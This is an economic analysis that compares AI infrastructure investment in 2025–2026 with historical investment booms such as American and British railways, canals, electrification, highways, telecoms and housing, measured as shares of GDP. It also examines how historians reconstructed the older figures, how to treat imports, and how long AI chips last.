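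### Imports and the contribution to GDP

A chip from Taiwan in a Texas data center is part of American investment, but it adds almost nothing to American GDP. Economists calculate GDP as

GDP = C + I + G + X − M

where C is household consumption, I is investment, G is government purchases, X is exports and M is imports. If a company imports a $4 million rack of chips, I and M both rise by $4 million and GDP stays the same. The subtraction doesn't mean that the import hurt the economy. It removes something that the investment figure included but Americans did not produce.

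A product with both foreign and domestic parts adds only its domestic portion to GDP. In an example from The Spokesman-Review's *This economic idea transfixed Wall Street and Washington*, a $50,000 American truck with $10,000 of foreign parts adds $40,000. The foreign share of a data center is much larger, since computing equipment makes up most of its cost and most of that equipment comes from Asia or Mexico.

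Economists who don't subtract imports get far larger estimates of AI's effect on growth. The Spokesman-Review found estimates of AI's direct share of American growth in 2025 that ranged from zero to 92%. Ernie Tedeschi, chief economist at the payments company Stripe, calculated that spending on computers contributed 1.7 percentage points of the 2% annualized growth in the first quarter of 2026, but only 0.4 points after subtracting imports, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Is Distorting Practically Everything About the Economy*.

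Furman's November 2026 estimates also include the boom's indirect effects. He used the Federal Reserve's main model of the American economy to compare the actual economy with one in which spending on computers, communications equipment and data centers had followed its old trend. The extra spending began in mid-2024 and reached 1.3% of GDP by the third quarter of 2026. He assumed that 75% of it went to imports, with shares of about 90% for computers, 80% for communications equipment and 10% for construction. That leaves about 0.3% of GDP in extra American production.

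The final effect on GDP in the model is also about 0.3%. Extra production raises incomes and therefore spending, but in the model the Federal Reserve raises interest rates in response, which discourages other borrowers, such as home buyers. Unemployment is about 0.1 percentage points lower than it would have been. Including the stock market boom, which makes shareholders richer and more willing to spend, doubles the effect on GDP to 0.6% and lowers unemployment by 0.3 points.

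Furman cautions that this is only one model. He also left out any productivity gains from AI, which he considers small so far. His 0.3% isn't comparable with Tedeschi's 0.4 points because it is the total effect on the level of GDP after more than two years of the boom. Tedeschi's figure is an annualized growth rate for one quarter, which raises the level of GDP by only about 0.1%.

Other kinds of investment have weakened during the AI boom. Excluding computers, communications equipment and data centers, American private investment fell from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–2024 to 16.1%. Furman finds that construction of factories, offices and warehouses dropped by 13% or more over the past year. AI spending may have displaced some of this investment by raising the price of equipment, workers and credit, but high interest rates and the end of a factory-building boom could also explain the decline.

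An imported chip can train a model as well as an American one can, so gross investment is the right measure of how quickly companies are accumulating resources. Investment net of imports measures how much the buildout is helping the American economy while it is under way.

### The United States and the rest of the world

Goldman Sachs estimated in August that worldwide AI investment in 2026 would be about $1 trillion, or 0.9% of world GDP. According to Asianet Newsable's *Goldman Sachs Projects Steady Global Economic Growth for Year 2027*, it had raised the estimate by November to $1.1 trillion, which would be about 1% of world GDP.

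In the August estimate, the United States received 58% of the investment, although it produces about a quarter of the world's output. The remaining $419 billion was about 0.5% of the rest of the world's GDP, less than a third of what the United States received as a share of its own GDP.

TS Lombard considers the boom even more concentrated in the United States, which it estimates accounts for over 80% of a world total of $800 billion. The two firms' estimates for the United States are close, at $581 billion from Goldman Sachs and a little over $640 billion from TS Lombard. They differ mainly on the rest of the world, where Goldman Sachs finds more than twice as much investment. One possible reason is that Goldman Sachs includes a broad group of Asian companies with a stake in AI, so its figure may cover chipmakers' factories as well as data centers.

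Official statistics suggest that few other rich countries are having a boom like the American one. Apricitas found that investment in computers in Canada and Britain was still below its 2022 peak, and that it was not accelerating rapidly in Japan or the European Union. China came closest, but its investment in software and information technology had risen only about 20% in a year, from a much lower level. Taiwan's economy had grown 12.4% since late 2024, largely by selling equipment to American data centers.

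Most figures for earlier booms cover a single country, so the American share is the fairer one to set beside them.

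## Establishing what earlier investment booms cost

The US government's annual GDP figures begin in 1929, so historians have to estimate both the spending and the size of the economy to work out what share went into canals, railways or early power stations. These estimates can look as exact as modern statistics. Prospect's *AI's railroad to corruption*, for example, cites Van Nieuwerburgh's estimate that American railway investment was 2.24% of GDP a year between 1870 and 1890.

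### Reconstructing railway spending

One way to estimate how much the railways invested is to count what they owned. The economic historian Albert Fishlow counted track, locomotives, freight cars and passenger cars, adjusted each for changes in quality, and valued them all at the prices of a single year. The growth in the total between two dates shows how much the railways invested, after subtracting wear and retirements.

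In *Capital in the Nineteenth Century*, Gallman and Rhode (2020) use Fishlow's figures because they consider them more reliable than the railways' accounts. The 1860 census put the total cost of building American railways at $1,151.6 million. But railways often paid for construction materials with their own shares and recorded the assets at well above their cash price. Fishlow corrected for this, removed land and unrelated property, and added railways that the census had missed. His total was $990.7 million, 14% less than the census figure.

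Counts like these work well from one decade to the next, but they don't show spending in a particular year. The usual source for that is Ulmer's *Capital in Transportation, Communications, and Public Utilities* (1960). From 1912 on, Ulmer had spending figures from the federal railway regulator. For earlier years he had only the reports of state railway commissions, some of which recorded what individual companies had spent. He sampled these reports for 13 of the years between 1873 and 1911 and used the growth in track mileage to estimate the other years.

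His highest figure for the 1870s is $420 million, in 1871. He calculated it as follows:

1. The companies in his 1873 sample had $880 million of assets, 22.6% of the national total. They spent $77 million in the year to June 1873, or 8.8% of their assets.
2. He applied that percentage to the assets of all American railways, about $3,890 million, and got $341 million.
3. Railways added 5,981 miles of track that year. He assumed that spending per new mile, adjusted for construction costs, had been the same in the three years before.
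4. In the year to June 1871, railways added 8,075 miles, and his index of construction costs stood at 50.8, compared with 55.2 in 1873. Spending was therefore 341 × (8,075 ÷ 5,981) × (50.8 ÷ 55.2), or $424 million.
5. He averaged this with the following year's $433 million to get a figure for calendar 1871, then subtracted 2.1% for land.

The figure for 1871 is therefore extrapolated from one sample of companies two years later. The $3,890 million in the second step is also an estimate, because Ulmer had no national total for the early 1870s and interpolated linearly between 1860 and 1876. The interpolation looks reasonable, since it puts assets in 1872 at 83% of their 1876 level, close to the 84% for track mileage.

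The assumption in the third step is weaker. By his next sample, in 1877, spending per new mile had fallen by a quarter after adjusting for costs. If the 1877 ratio had applied in 1871, spending that year would have been about $315 million. Across all the sample years, the highest ratio was nearly seven times the lowest, partly because railways also spent money on things other than new track.

Ulmer tested the method on 1912–1928, a period for which he knew the true figures. He kept the figures for every fourth year and estimated the rest from track mileage. His estimates were off by 12% on average and by 46% in the worst year, and they moved in the wrong direction in 7 years out of 16. Nine-year averages were more accurate, with errors of at most 10%, and always moved in the right direction. He therefore based his analysis on nine-year averages and called the yearly changes before 1910 "rough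 approximations". He thought track mileage was probably a better guide in the early years, when more of the money went into new lines. But the years 1870–1872 have a sample on only one side, so they are harder to estimate than the gaps in his test.

### Where the 6 percent peak comes from

In 2025 many people compared AI spending with a railway peak of 6% of GDP. Willison (2025) quoted technology analyst Paul Kedrosky's estimate that AI data center spending had reached about 20% of the railway peak as a share of GDP. According to Justin Fox's Bloomberg column, republished by Advisor Perspectives (2025), Kedrosky was comparing 1.2% for AI with 6% for railways. Tunguz also gives 6%, dates it to 1870, and credits Ulmer via an investment firm.

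Ulmer's table gives railway spending of $380 million in 1870, $420 million in 1871 and $379 million in 1872. Modern estimates put GDP at about $7.5–8 billion in both 1870 and 1871, which makes the railways' share about 5% in the first year and 5.5% in the second. For the share to be 6%, GDP would have to be only $6.3 billion in 1870 or $7 billion in 1871.

Fox did this division using GDP estimates from the website MeasuringWorth and found a peak "approaching 6%". Ahamed gives a peak of $400 million a year, or nearly 5% of GDP. His figure is close to $393 million, the average of Ulmer's figures for 1870–1872. The two peaks could therefore come from the same data, with Fox using a single year and Ahamed averaging several.

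The 6% may be 5.5% rounded up, or it may come from an older, lower estimate of GDP. Someone may also have mistakenly used Ulmer's estimate of total investment in transportation, communications and public utilities, which includes ships, gasworks and waterworks, instead of his railway estimate. That total was $452 million in 1870, or about 5.8% of GDP, close to Tunguz's figure for that year. But both the total and railway spending alone were higher in 1871, so neither explains why he dates the peak to 1870.

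Ulmer's figures best support a peak of 5–5.5% of GDP, but the true share could easily have been 4%. The nine-year averages that Ulmer trusted are much lower. Spending averaged $225 million a year from 1870 to 1878, about 2.7% of GDP.

Estimates of the long-run average agree much more closely. Ahamed gives about 2.5% for the 1870s and 1880s, Fox gives 2.4%, and Van Nieuwerburgh gives 2.24% for 1870–1890. Ulmer's figures for those 21 years total $5.1 billion, an average of $243 million a year. Averaging each year's percentage of GDP gives about 2.4%, while dividing total spending by total GDP gives about 2.3%, because the second method gives less weight to the early years, when the economy was smaller.

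The three extrapolated years, which are the least reliable, account for 23% of the $5.1 billion, and without them the average falls to about 2%. All these figures are gross, so they include the replacement of worn-out track and equipment. By Ulmer's estimates, net investment was $3.3 billion, or about 1.5% of GDP.

Confusing a boom's average investment with its peak causes larger errors than any of these disputes. Columbia Business School, describing Van Nieuwerburgh's March 2026 draft, reported that AI investment of 2.8% of GDP would be larger than the railway boom "at its peak". But the draft compared it with the railways' average of 2.4%, and their peak was about twice that.

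### One paper, two sets of figures

Van Nieuwerburgh changed all four of his historical averages between March and September 2026:

| Average share of US GDP | March draft | September draft |
|---|---|---|
| Railways | 2.4% (1865–1890) | 2.24% (1870–1890) |
| Electrification, 1905–1925 | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| Highways, 1956–1973 | 1.6% | 1.13% |
| Telecoms, 1996–2003 | 0.8% | 1.1% |

The change for railways is small and probably comes from the new starting date, which matches the first year of Ulmer's series. The other changes are much larger. The figure for electrification fell by more than half, and telecoms went from the smallest of the four booms to nearly level with highways. Van Nieuwerburgh's March draft cites no sources for these averages, which makes the changes impossible to trace directly. Other data suggest they depend largely on what each category includes.

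Ulmer's tables can be used to check the estimates for electrification. He studied steam railways, electric power, telephones, streetcars and local buses in detail. Excluding steam railways, his total for investment between 1905 and 1925 is $11.4 billion, or about 1% of GDP, which is close to the March figure. Power companies alone spent $126 million in 1907, about 0.4% of GDP, and an average of $715 million a year in 1923–1927, about 0.8%, so an average of 0.5% for the whole period is plausible for electric power alone. The March draft may have used the broader group and the September draft the narrower one.

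Either choice is defensible because streetcars ran on electricity, though including telephones is harder to justify. Both leave out the motors factories bought and the wiring homeowners paid for, but Van Nieuwerburgh's AI figure includes the chips that use the electricity as well as the buildings and power supply.

Like his railway figures, Ulmer's electricity figures are more reliable over several years than for any one year. For years before 1920, he estimated spending over five-year periods from census reports and then divided it among the years. When he applied the method to periods with known totals, his estimate was within 1% for 1923–1927 but 8.6% too high for 1928–1932.

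The highway figures also seem to cover more than the interstate system. The March draft describes its 1.6% as interstate highway construction, and CNA's *Financing of historic AI buildout raises systemic risks in US, researcher says* describes the September figure of 1.13% the same way. American GDP from 1956 to 1973 totaled about $14.3 trillion, and 1.13% of that is about $160 billion. The government's final estimate of the interstate system's entire cost, made in 1991, was about $129 billion, so even the lower percentage must include other roads. The Irish Times' *Are we ready for the AI bubble bursting?* (2026) more accurately describes it as spending on highways.

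Tunguz puts highway spending in 1964 at 2% of GDP. That is nearly $14 billion, more than a tenth of the interstates' total cost, so the figure probably covers all road spending, perhaps including maintenance. A fair average for all new highways is 1.1–1.6% of GDP, and the share for the interstates alone must be well below 1%.

For telecoms, the March figure fits the available company data better. According to Marciniak's figures, capital spending by publicly traded American telecoms companies was about 0.6% of GDP in 1995, 1.2% in 2000 and 0.4% in 2002. If spending rose and fell smoothly in between, it averaged about 0.8% from 1996 to 2003. An average of 1.1% would require spending to stay near its peak for almost the whole period. The September draft probably includes other spending, such as that of private companies, or equipment that other businesses bought for their own networks.

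Other writers define this boom far more broadly. Ahamed says the fiber buildout raised "IT investment" from 3% of GDP in 1995 to nearly 5% in 2000. Fox gives a peak of 4.6% in the last quarter of 2000. These figures include computers and software bought by every kind of business, so most of the money had nothing to do with fiber. They are reliable for a boom in information technology, but using them for telecoms makes that boom look about four times as large as it was.

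### Canals, British railways and housing

Investment in American canals averaged about 0.4% of GDP a year between 1815 and 1840, much less than their reputation suggests. Gallman and Rhode report that governments and companies invested $107 million over the period, or about $4.3 million a year, in an economy that averaged roughly $1 billion. Building sped up between 1835 and 1840, when canal construction cost about $47 million in total, or roughly 0.6% of GDP a year.

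The cost estimates are fairly good, because economic historians have reconstructed annual construction spending. The census gives slightly higher figures, apparently because it includes some maintenance and property other than canals. The GDP estimates are less reliable. In the 1830s most Americans worked on farms, and many consumed much of what they produced, so estimates of total output depend on assumptions about goods that nobody sold.

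The British railway mania of the 1840s was larger, relative to the economy, than any American railway boom. From Poverty to Progress' *How the Railroad Transformed Britain and Enabled Global Economic Growth* calls the construction boom the largest capital investment boom in history up to that time. The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko and other historians of the mania put railway spending at close to 7% of national income in 1847, its peak year.

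The capital that British railway companies raised gives a rough check on construction spending. It grew from about £70 million at the end of 1844 to about £240 million at the end of 1850. The increase of £170 million was about 30% of one year's national income, or an average of 5% a year for six years. The check is only rough because the companies also spent some of the capital on land and lawyers, and did not spend all of it immediately.

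Railway plans far exceeded actual spending. In 1846, Parliament authorized companies to raise roughly £130 million, nearly a quarter of national income, but they never built many of the lines. Measuring the railway mania by authorized capital instead of actual spending would make it look several times as large in its peak year. Counting announced data centers could inflate AI investment in the same way.

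Some estimates measure spending as a share of total investment instead of GDP. Semafor reports that railways accounted for between 6% and 20% of all capital spending in the 1840s. The same spending is always a larger share of investment than of GDP, because investment is only part of GDP. If a country invests 15% of its GDP and 20% of that investment goes to railways, railway investment is 3% of GDP.

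The cost of the housing boom is the easiest to establish because official statistics track residential investment. In the United States, this investment, which includes new homes and renovations, averaged about 6% of GDP from 2002 to 2006 and peaked at nearly 7% in 2005. It is normally between 4% and 5% of GDP, so the boom added roughly two percentage points at its peak. Total investment therefore overstates the housing boom, but it is a fair measure of the railway and canal booms, because railways and canals had no comparable normal level of investment before they were invented.

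### Government programs

Tunguz ranks AI in a single table with railways, highways, the Second World War, the New Deal, the Apollo moon program, and the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. The war ranks first, at 37.8% of GDP in 1944. In a footnote, he divides $63 billion of defense spending by a GDP of $175 billion, which gives 36%. The discrepancy matters less than the fact that the figure measures defense spending.

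Much of a wartime budget goes to soldiers' pay, food, fuel and ammunition, which aren't capital investment because they don't create lasting assets. Modern national accounts count warships and bombers as government investment, but these don't produce anything for sale. The part of the war effort most like a data center boom was building factories. By common estimates, the government and private companies spent roughly $25 billion on industrial plants and equipment between 1940 and 1945, or 2–3% of GDP. Any private boom looks tiny next to the whole war budget, but the spending on factories alone was similar in scale to the spending on railways.

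The New Deal, at 7.7% of GDP in 1936, has a similar problem, since much of the money was relief for the unemployed. The Manhattan Project is closer to capital investment, because most of its budget went to building and running plants in Tennessee and Washington State. Apollo mainly paid for research, engineering and single-use rockets.

Tunguz describes all his figures as spending in a single peak year, but two of them appear to cover more than that. He puts the Manhattan Project at $36 billion in 2025 dollars, or 0.9% of GDP. That is about $2 billion in the money of the time, the usual estimate for the whole multi-year project. Spending in its peak year was closer to 0.4% of GDP. His figure for Apollo, $59 billion or 0.7% of GDP, matches NASA's entire budget for 1966, of which Apollo received about half.

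Errors like these grow when people add the figures together. PolicyAlpha's *AI Capital and Institutional Constraints* (2026) claims that AI spending, as a share of GDP, now exceeds the combined peaks of the Manhattan Project, the interstate highways, Apollo and the electricity buildout of the 1940s. On Tunguz's figures, the first three alone add up to 3.6% of GDP. If we use about 0.4% each for the Manhattan Project and Apollo, and count only the interstates instead of all roads, those three could total less than half that. So the claim could be right or wrong depending on whose figures one uses. The sum also combines peaks from different decades, so it doesn't describe what the country spent in any one year.

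### The historical figures

The table leaves out the war, the Manhattan Project and Apollo because most of their spending was not comparable investment. It includes highways, even though governments paid for them, because the roads are lasting assets. The British figures are shares of British national income, and the rest are shares of US GDP. Where a source gives only a dollar amount, the percentage uses an approximate GDP figure.

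| Case | Period | Average share | Peak share | Source | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US canals | 1815–1840 | About 0.4% | About 0.6% (average for 1835–1840) | Gallman and Rhode | Fair for costs, weak for GDP |
| British railways | 1845–1850 | About 5% | Close to 7% (1847) | Odlyzko and other historians for the peak; capital raised for the average | Fair for the peak, rough for the average |
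| US railways | 1870–1890 | 2.2–2.5% | 5–5.5% (1871) | Ulmer, Advisor Perspectives, Ahamed, Van Nieuwerburgh | Fairly good for the average, weak for the peak |
| US electric power | 1905–1925 | About 0.5% | About 0.8% (average for 1923–1927) | Van Nieuwerburgh for the average, Ulmer for the peak | Fair |
| US electric power, telephones, streetcars and local buses | 1905–1925 | About 1% | About 1.5% (1924) | Ulmer | Fair |
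| US highways of all kinds | 1956–1973 | 1.1–1.6% | 2% (1964) | Van Nieuwerburgh for the average, Tunguz for the peak | Good underlying records, but unclear what the figures include |
| US telecoms | 1996–2003 | 0.8–1.1% | 1.2% (2000) | Van Nieuwerburgh for the average, Tunguz for the peak | Good for public companies, less certain for the whole industry |
| US information technology, including software | 1995–2000 | About 4% | 4.6% (late 2000) | Ahamed and Advisor Perspectives | Good, but much broader than telecoms |
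| US housing | 2002–2006 | About 6% | Nearly 7% (2005) | Official statistics | Good, but includes 4–5% in normal building |

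## Comparing the spending as a share of the economy

As a share of GDP, AI spending in 2026 is above the peak of the American telecoms boom, slightly below the long-run average for American railways, and about a third of the railways' peak. AI's share is rising faster than the equivalent shares did in the telecoms or housing booms, but probably more slowly than in the American and British railway booms.

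### Averages and peaks

In 2025, the last full year of AI spending, the hyperscalers' capital expenditure was 1.4% of US GDP, according to *The AI Capex Boom Is Building Twice as Fast* by Torsten Slok (2026), chief economist of the asset manager Apollo. That figure includes warehouses and foreign data centers. Excluding these and adding smaller builders, roughly as Goldman Sachs does for 2026, gives about 0.7%.

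The narrower figure is above the averages for canals (0.4%) and electric power (0.5%) but below the average for telecoms (0.8–1.1%). The broader figure is above the telecoms average and within the range for highways (1.1–1.6%). Both are well below the railways' average of 2.2–2.5%.

For 2026, the answer depends on which estimate one uses:

| Estimate of AI spending in 2026 | Share of US GDP | Compared with the railway average (2.2–2.5%) |
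|---|---|---|
| Furman, above trend, third quarter | 1.3% | Below |
| Goldman Sachs | 1.8% | Below |
| TS Lombard | About 2% | Slightly below |
| Wachter and Wachter | 2.4% | Level |
| Van Nieuwerburgh | About 4% | Well above |

Wachter and Wachter's figure includes foreign and non-AI spending, and Van Nieuwerburgh's probably reflects plans more than actual spending. The better estimates are all below the railway average. By TS Lombard's own estimate, AI has not yet overtaken the railway boom, but the firm expects it to do so and become the largest infrastructure project in American history, according to Forbes Hrvatska's *Ulaganja SAD-a u umjetnu inteligenciju dosegnut će 2% BDP-a*.

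AI spending may reach the railway average at the end of 2026. The four largest hyperscalers spent about $133 billion in the first quarter, $172 billion in the second and $210 billion in the third, and their targets imply about $215 billion in the fourth. Subtracting their 2022 spending of about $37.5 billion a quarter leaves $172.5 billion for the third quarter, 19% above the quarterly average for the year. If the rest of the industry followed the same pattern, Goldman Sachs' figure of 1.8% for the year corresponds to about 2.1% in the third quarter and 2.2% in the fourth.

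But this compares AI's highest quarter with the railways' average over 21 years. A comparable AI average has to include the boom's slow early years. The table uses such averages and multiplies each by the number of years to get a cumulative total. Both AI rows rely on targets or forecasts for the last quarter of 2026.

| Boom | Years | Average share of GDP | Peak share of GDP | Cumulative total, as a share of one year's GDP |
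|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI in the United States, roughly on Goldman Sachs' definition | 2023–2026 | 0.7% | 1.8% (2026) | 3% |
| All hyperscaler spending, worldwide | 2023–2026 | 1.3% | 2.5% (2026) | 5% |
| US telecoms | 1996–2003 | 0.8–1.1% | 1.2% | 6–9% |
| US electric power | 1905–1925 | 0.5% | 0.8% | 10% |
| US canals | 1815–1840 | 0.4% | 0.6% | 10% |
| US highways | 1956–1973 | 1.1–1.6% | 2% | 20–29% |
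| British railways | 1845–1850 | 5% | Close to 7% | 30% |
| US housing | 2002–2006 | 6% | 6.6% | 30% |
| US railways | 1870–1890 | 2.2–2.5% | 5–5.5% | 46–53% |

AI has the smallest cumulative total in the table, even when that total includes everything the hyperscalers spend. This is mostly because the AI boom is only four years old. At 2% of GDP a year, AI spending would take more than 20 years to match the total for the American railways.

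AI ranks higher when the comparison is of peak spending. Its peak is unknown because spending is still rising, but the 2026 level is already above the peaks for canals, electric power and telecoms, and close to the peak for highways, which covers all roads. It is far above spending on the interstates alone, which Forbes Hrvatska puts at 0.4–0.7% of GDP a year. AI remains well below the railway peak of 1871. The true railway figure could easily have been 4% of GDP instead of 5–5.5%, but even 4% is more than twice Goldman Sachs' estimate for AI.

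Some well-known claims of a record avoid this problem by leaving out the railways. Thompson (2026), in *Yes, AI Is a Bubble. There Is No Question*, describes a chart by Michael Cembalest of JP Morgan that makes much the same claim as PolicyAlpha, that AI spending in 2026 exceeds the combined peaks of several earlier projects, most of them government programs. Both lists omit the railways and housing, the two largest private booms. Other claims measure spending in dollars, and a dollar record is much easier to set in an economy as large as today's. For example, investingLive's *AI infrastructure spending is the largest non-war project in human history* (2026) cites four hyperscalers' plans to spend $725 billion in 2026.

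### Slok's three readings

Slok compares AI with the telecoms and housing booms by the level of spending as a share of GDP, the total change in that share, and how fast it changed. The AI figures he emphasizes include analysts' forecasts that hyperscalers will spend 3.1% of GDP in 2027. The table gives his results, followed by the same calculations without the forecasts.

| | AI, with forecasts for 2027 | AI, to 2025 | AI, to 2026 | Housing | Telecoms |
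|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level (share of GDP) | 3.1% | 1.4% | 2.5% | 6.6% | 1.2% |
| Total change (percentage points) | 2.5 | 0.8 | 1.9 | 2.2 | 0.4 |
| Speed (percentage points a year) | 0.85 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.15 |

With forecasts included, AI spending reaches a higher share of GDP than telecoms spending did but a lower share than housing, and it rises further and faster than either. It grows from 0.6% of GDP in 2023 to 3.1% in 2027. Its speed is the average rise from 1.4% in 2025 to 3.1% in 2027, about 0.85 percentage points a year. For housing, Slok measures the total change from the mid-1990s to 2005 and the speed over the fastest stretch, from 5.1% in 2002 to 6.6% in 2005, about 0.5 percentage points a year.

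Through 2025, the last complete year, AI trails housing on all three measures. It gained 0.8 percentage points in two years, or 0.4 a year, compared with 0.5 a year for housing. Slok published his note in August 2026, so his claim that the AI buildout was nearly twice as fast as housing's was largely a forecast at the time.

Hyperscalers' spending targets for 2026 come to about 2.5% of GDP, and the four largest had spent about 70% of theirs by the end of September. Including 2026, AI spending has risen by 1.9 percentage points of GDP in three years, or about 0.6 a year. That is faster than housing spending rose in its best three years, though the total increase is still slightly smaller than housing's.

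The lead in speed also holds on measures other than worldwide hyperscaler spending. Furman's above-trend measure rose from zero in mid-2024 to 1.3% of GDP in the third quarter of 2026, also about 0.6 points a year. By Goldman Sachs' definition, US AI investment rose from almost nothing in 2023 to 1.8% of GDP in 2026, again about 0.6 points a year.

But Slok's comparison leaves out railways, where investment probably rose faster than it has in AI. American railways added roughly 3,000 miles of track in 1868 and 7,400 in 1871. If spending per mile was about the same in both years, as Ulmer assumed when he filled in missing years, railway investment rose from about 2% of GDP to more than 5% in three years, or about 1.1 percentage points a year. If the peak was only 4%, the same calculation gives 0.8, still above AI's 0.6. British railway investment rose even faster, from about 1% of national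 income in 1844 to close to 7% in 1847, or 2 points a year.

These economies were much smaller than today's United States, and one industry can more easily make up a large share of a small economy, especially if foreign investors help fund it. Ahamed notes that Europe had long been a main source of finance for American railways. So although AI's pace isn't a record, it may be more impressive than its ranking suggests.

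Vanguard's chart, which lines up booms by age, seems to contradict this. AI's share of GDP rises by about 1.1 points in its first three to four years, while the railways' share takes about five years to rise 1.3 points. But if Ulmer's figures are even roughly right, the railway boom that peaked in 1871 was larger than that, so Vanguard may have used a later boom or averaged over several years. Even on this chart AI isn't clearly the fastest, because investment in oil and gas rose by more than 1.2 points in about the same time as AI's rise.

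### The wider technology boom of the 1990s

The AI boom exceeds the telecoms boom in level, total change and speed, but telecoms was only one part of the 1990s technology boom. In his October 2025 column, republished by Advisor Perspectives, Fox argued that this wider boom was much larger than the AI boom so far.

Fox used official figures for private investment in software and information processing equipment, which includes computers and most telecoms equipment. This investment was 4.4% of GDP in the second quarter of 2025, just below the peak of 4.6% at the end of 2000. The two booms differed more in how much the share rose. It rose by nearly two percentage points between 1995 and 2000, according to Ahamed's figures, but by only 0.4 points between 2023 and 2025, according to Fox's.

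That 0.4 is surprisingly small. Jens Nordvig of the research firm Exante Data estimated from Nvidia's revenue that AI data centers alone had gone from 0.3% of GDP in 2023 to 1.3% in 2025, a rise of one percentage point. The official investment figures include imported equipment, so Fox's main explanation, that they leave out imported technology, is probably wrong. More likely, the statistics undercount chips, or companies cut other technology spending to pay for AI, a possibility Fox also raises. If companies did cut other spending, AI's growth overstates how much extra money is going into technology.

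The International Monetary Fund (IMF) has compared AI with the dot-com years several times, and AI has looked larger in each successive comparison. In October 2025, IMF data showed that AI-related investment had risen by less than 0.4% of US GDP since 2022, compared with 1.2% for the dot-com boom between 1995 and 2000, according to BusinessWorld's *AI investment boom may lead to bust, but not likely systemic crisis*. Three months later, the IMF's *Global Economy Shakes Off Tariff Shock Amid Tech-Driven Boom* (2026) reported that technology investment was at its highest share of US output since 2001, broadly similar to dot-com levels. It added that the rise had been more gradual than in the 1990s and had accelerated markedly only in 2025.

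In its latest statement, from October 2026, the IMF said AI investment will likely exceed the sums that went into the railroads, the electricity grid and the internet, according to ETV Bharat's *AI Boom Could Trigger Sharp Equity Market Correction* (2026). The forecast doesn't specify whether the sums are in dollars or shares of GDP.

Spending has grown so much since the first two comparisons that both are out of date. Furman's figure of 1.3% of GDP for the third quarter of 2026 is slightly more than the IMF's 1.2% for the whole dot-com boom, and AI spending reached it in a little over two years instead of five. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because Furman measures spending above a trend and leaves out software. But the comparison suggests that the AI boom has matched the total increase of the wider technology boom, at about twice the speed. Compared with Ahamed's larger figure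 for the 1990s, the AI increase is still smaller in total but faster, at 0.6 percentage points a year compared with about 0.4.

By the broadest measure, spending is already at a record share of GDP. Parkiet's *AI jest największym motorem wzrostu gospodarczego USA* cites a Bloomberg analysis that puts AI spending at about 8% of American GDP, compared with a peak of nearly 6.5% in 2000 for technology equipment, software, and research and development (R&D). But 8% of GDP is about $2.6 trillion a year, three times what the five hyperscalers plan to spend worldwide, so the 8% must cover the same broad group as the 6.5%, including drug companies' research and ordinary business software.

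A record in this group is weak evidence of an unusual boom. Fox expected technology investment to pass its 2000 peak soon anyway, which he noted would fit its long-run upward trend. He left out R&D because it includes other industries' research and its share of GDP had been flat for five years.

At some companies, however, the spending was already more extreme than anything in the 1990s. Oracle's capital expenditure was 46.5% of its revenue over the four quarters before Fox wrote. WorldCom, the telecoms company that became a symbol of that era's excess, never reached so high a share.

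### How long the assets last

These shares count a dollar of railway track the same as a dollar of chips, although the track may last for decades and the chips for only a few years. Paul Kedrosky wrote in July 2025, "These are not railroads" (quoted in Willison, 2025). In *Talking With Paul Kedrosky* (Krugman, 2025), an interview with the economist Paul Krugman, Kedrosky compared a data center full of chips to a warehouse full of bananas.

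Kedrosky's argument is partly about wear. Training a model runs chips at full speed day and night, and the heat damages them. He puts the mean time between failures at about two and a half years, and says a data center with 10,000 to 20,000 chips should expect one to fail every three or four hours. These two figures are not very consistent. One failure every three or four hours is roughly 2,200 to 2,900 a year, or 11% to 29% of the chips. At that rate the average chip would last about three and a half to nine years.

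Chips also lose value when better ones appear. Princeton CITP's *Lifespan of AI Chips* puts their useful life at one to three years, accounting for both physical wear and obsolescence. It cites an unnamed Google architect on heat and electrical stress, and notes that Nvidia's GB200 runs models four to five times as fast as the H100.

Kedrosky says chips make up 60–70% of a data center's cost, in answer to the usual argument that the owner can simply install new chips because the building and power supply will outlast the old ones. His figure fits Van Nieuwerburgh's breakdown. In his March draft, Van Nieuwerburgh adds that lenders are starting to treat chips like leased aircraft, although chips have shorter lives and face a much greater risk of obsolescence.

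Prices for old chips are evidence against the shortest estimates of chip lifespan, which imply that chips are nearly worthless after three years. Nvidia launched the H100 in 2022, yet its rental price rose from just under $2 an hour in January 2026 to more than $2, and in some cases nearly $3, according to Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA A100, H100 and B200 rental prices rise*. Rents for the A100, which is two years older, were reportedly rising too. Barkr's quality-adjusted index of used AI chip prices was at a record high in March 2026, 18% above its July 2024 level.

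These prices reflect a shortage, so they don't prove that chips will keep their value once supply catches up. But they suggest that chips physically last longer than two or three years, since companies can't rent out chips that have failed.

Investors are arguing about the same question because it affects reported profits. A company spreads the cost of a chip over the years it expects to use it, so assuming a longer life raises the profit it reports in the early years. Michael Burry, the investor who predicted the 2008 housing collapse, estimated that big technology companies would understate these costs by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028, according to Fortune (2025). The research firm Alpine Macro thinks such fears are overstated, partly because new software also makes older chips faster. Burry's figure is about $59 billion a year, or 7% of what the five hyperscalers plan to spend in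 2026, which is serious for profits but wouldn't change where AI ranks among the earlier booms.

A short life also matters less if the asset pays for itself quickly. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) estimates that a data center earns back its cost in about a year at on-demand rental prices. This seems optimistic. Van Nieuwerburgh's example campus costs about $98,000 per chip. At the $5.50–$5.80 an hour that Digital Citizen reports for Nvidia's B200, a chip rented out every hour of the year earns about $50,000, so earning back the cost takes about two years, even before paying for electricity and staff. That is still quick compared with most infrastructure, but it leaves little time to make a profit if chips last only three years.

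### Replacement and net investment

Part of the spending on new assets replaces value that old assets have lost, and only the rest adds to the total stock. The split depends on how long assets last and how fast spending is growing.

Let *K* be the value of the assets at the start of a year, *d* the share of that value lost during the year, and *g* the yearly growth rate of spending. Under steady growth, the assets grow at the same rate as the spending. The year's spending therefore has to replace *dK* and add *gK*, which makes (*g* + *d*)*K* in total. The share that only replaces old assets is

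replacement share = *dK* ÷ (*g* + *d*)*K* = *d* ÷ (*g* + *d*)

For AI, 0.14 is a reasonable illustrative value for *d*. This is roughly the weighted average if chips and other computing equipment make up two-thirds of the assets and lose 20% of their value a year, while buildings and power equipment lose 3%. Hyperscaler spending grew by about 70% in 2025, so *g* is 0.7. For railways, the example assumes that assets lost 2.5% of their value a year and spending grew 5%.

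| Case | *d* | *g* | Replacement share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI at its 2025 pace | 0.14 | 0.7 | 17% |
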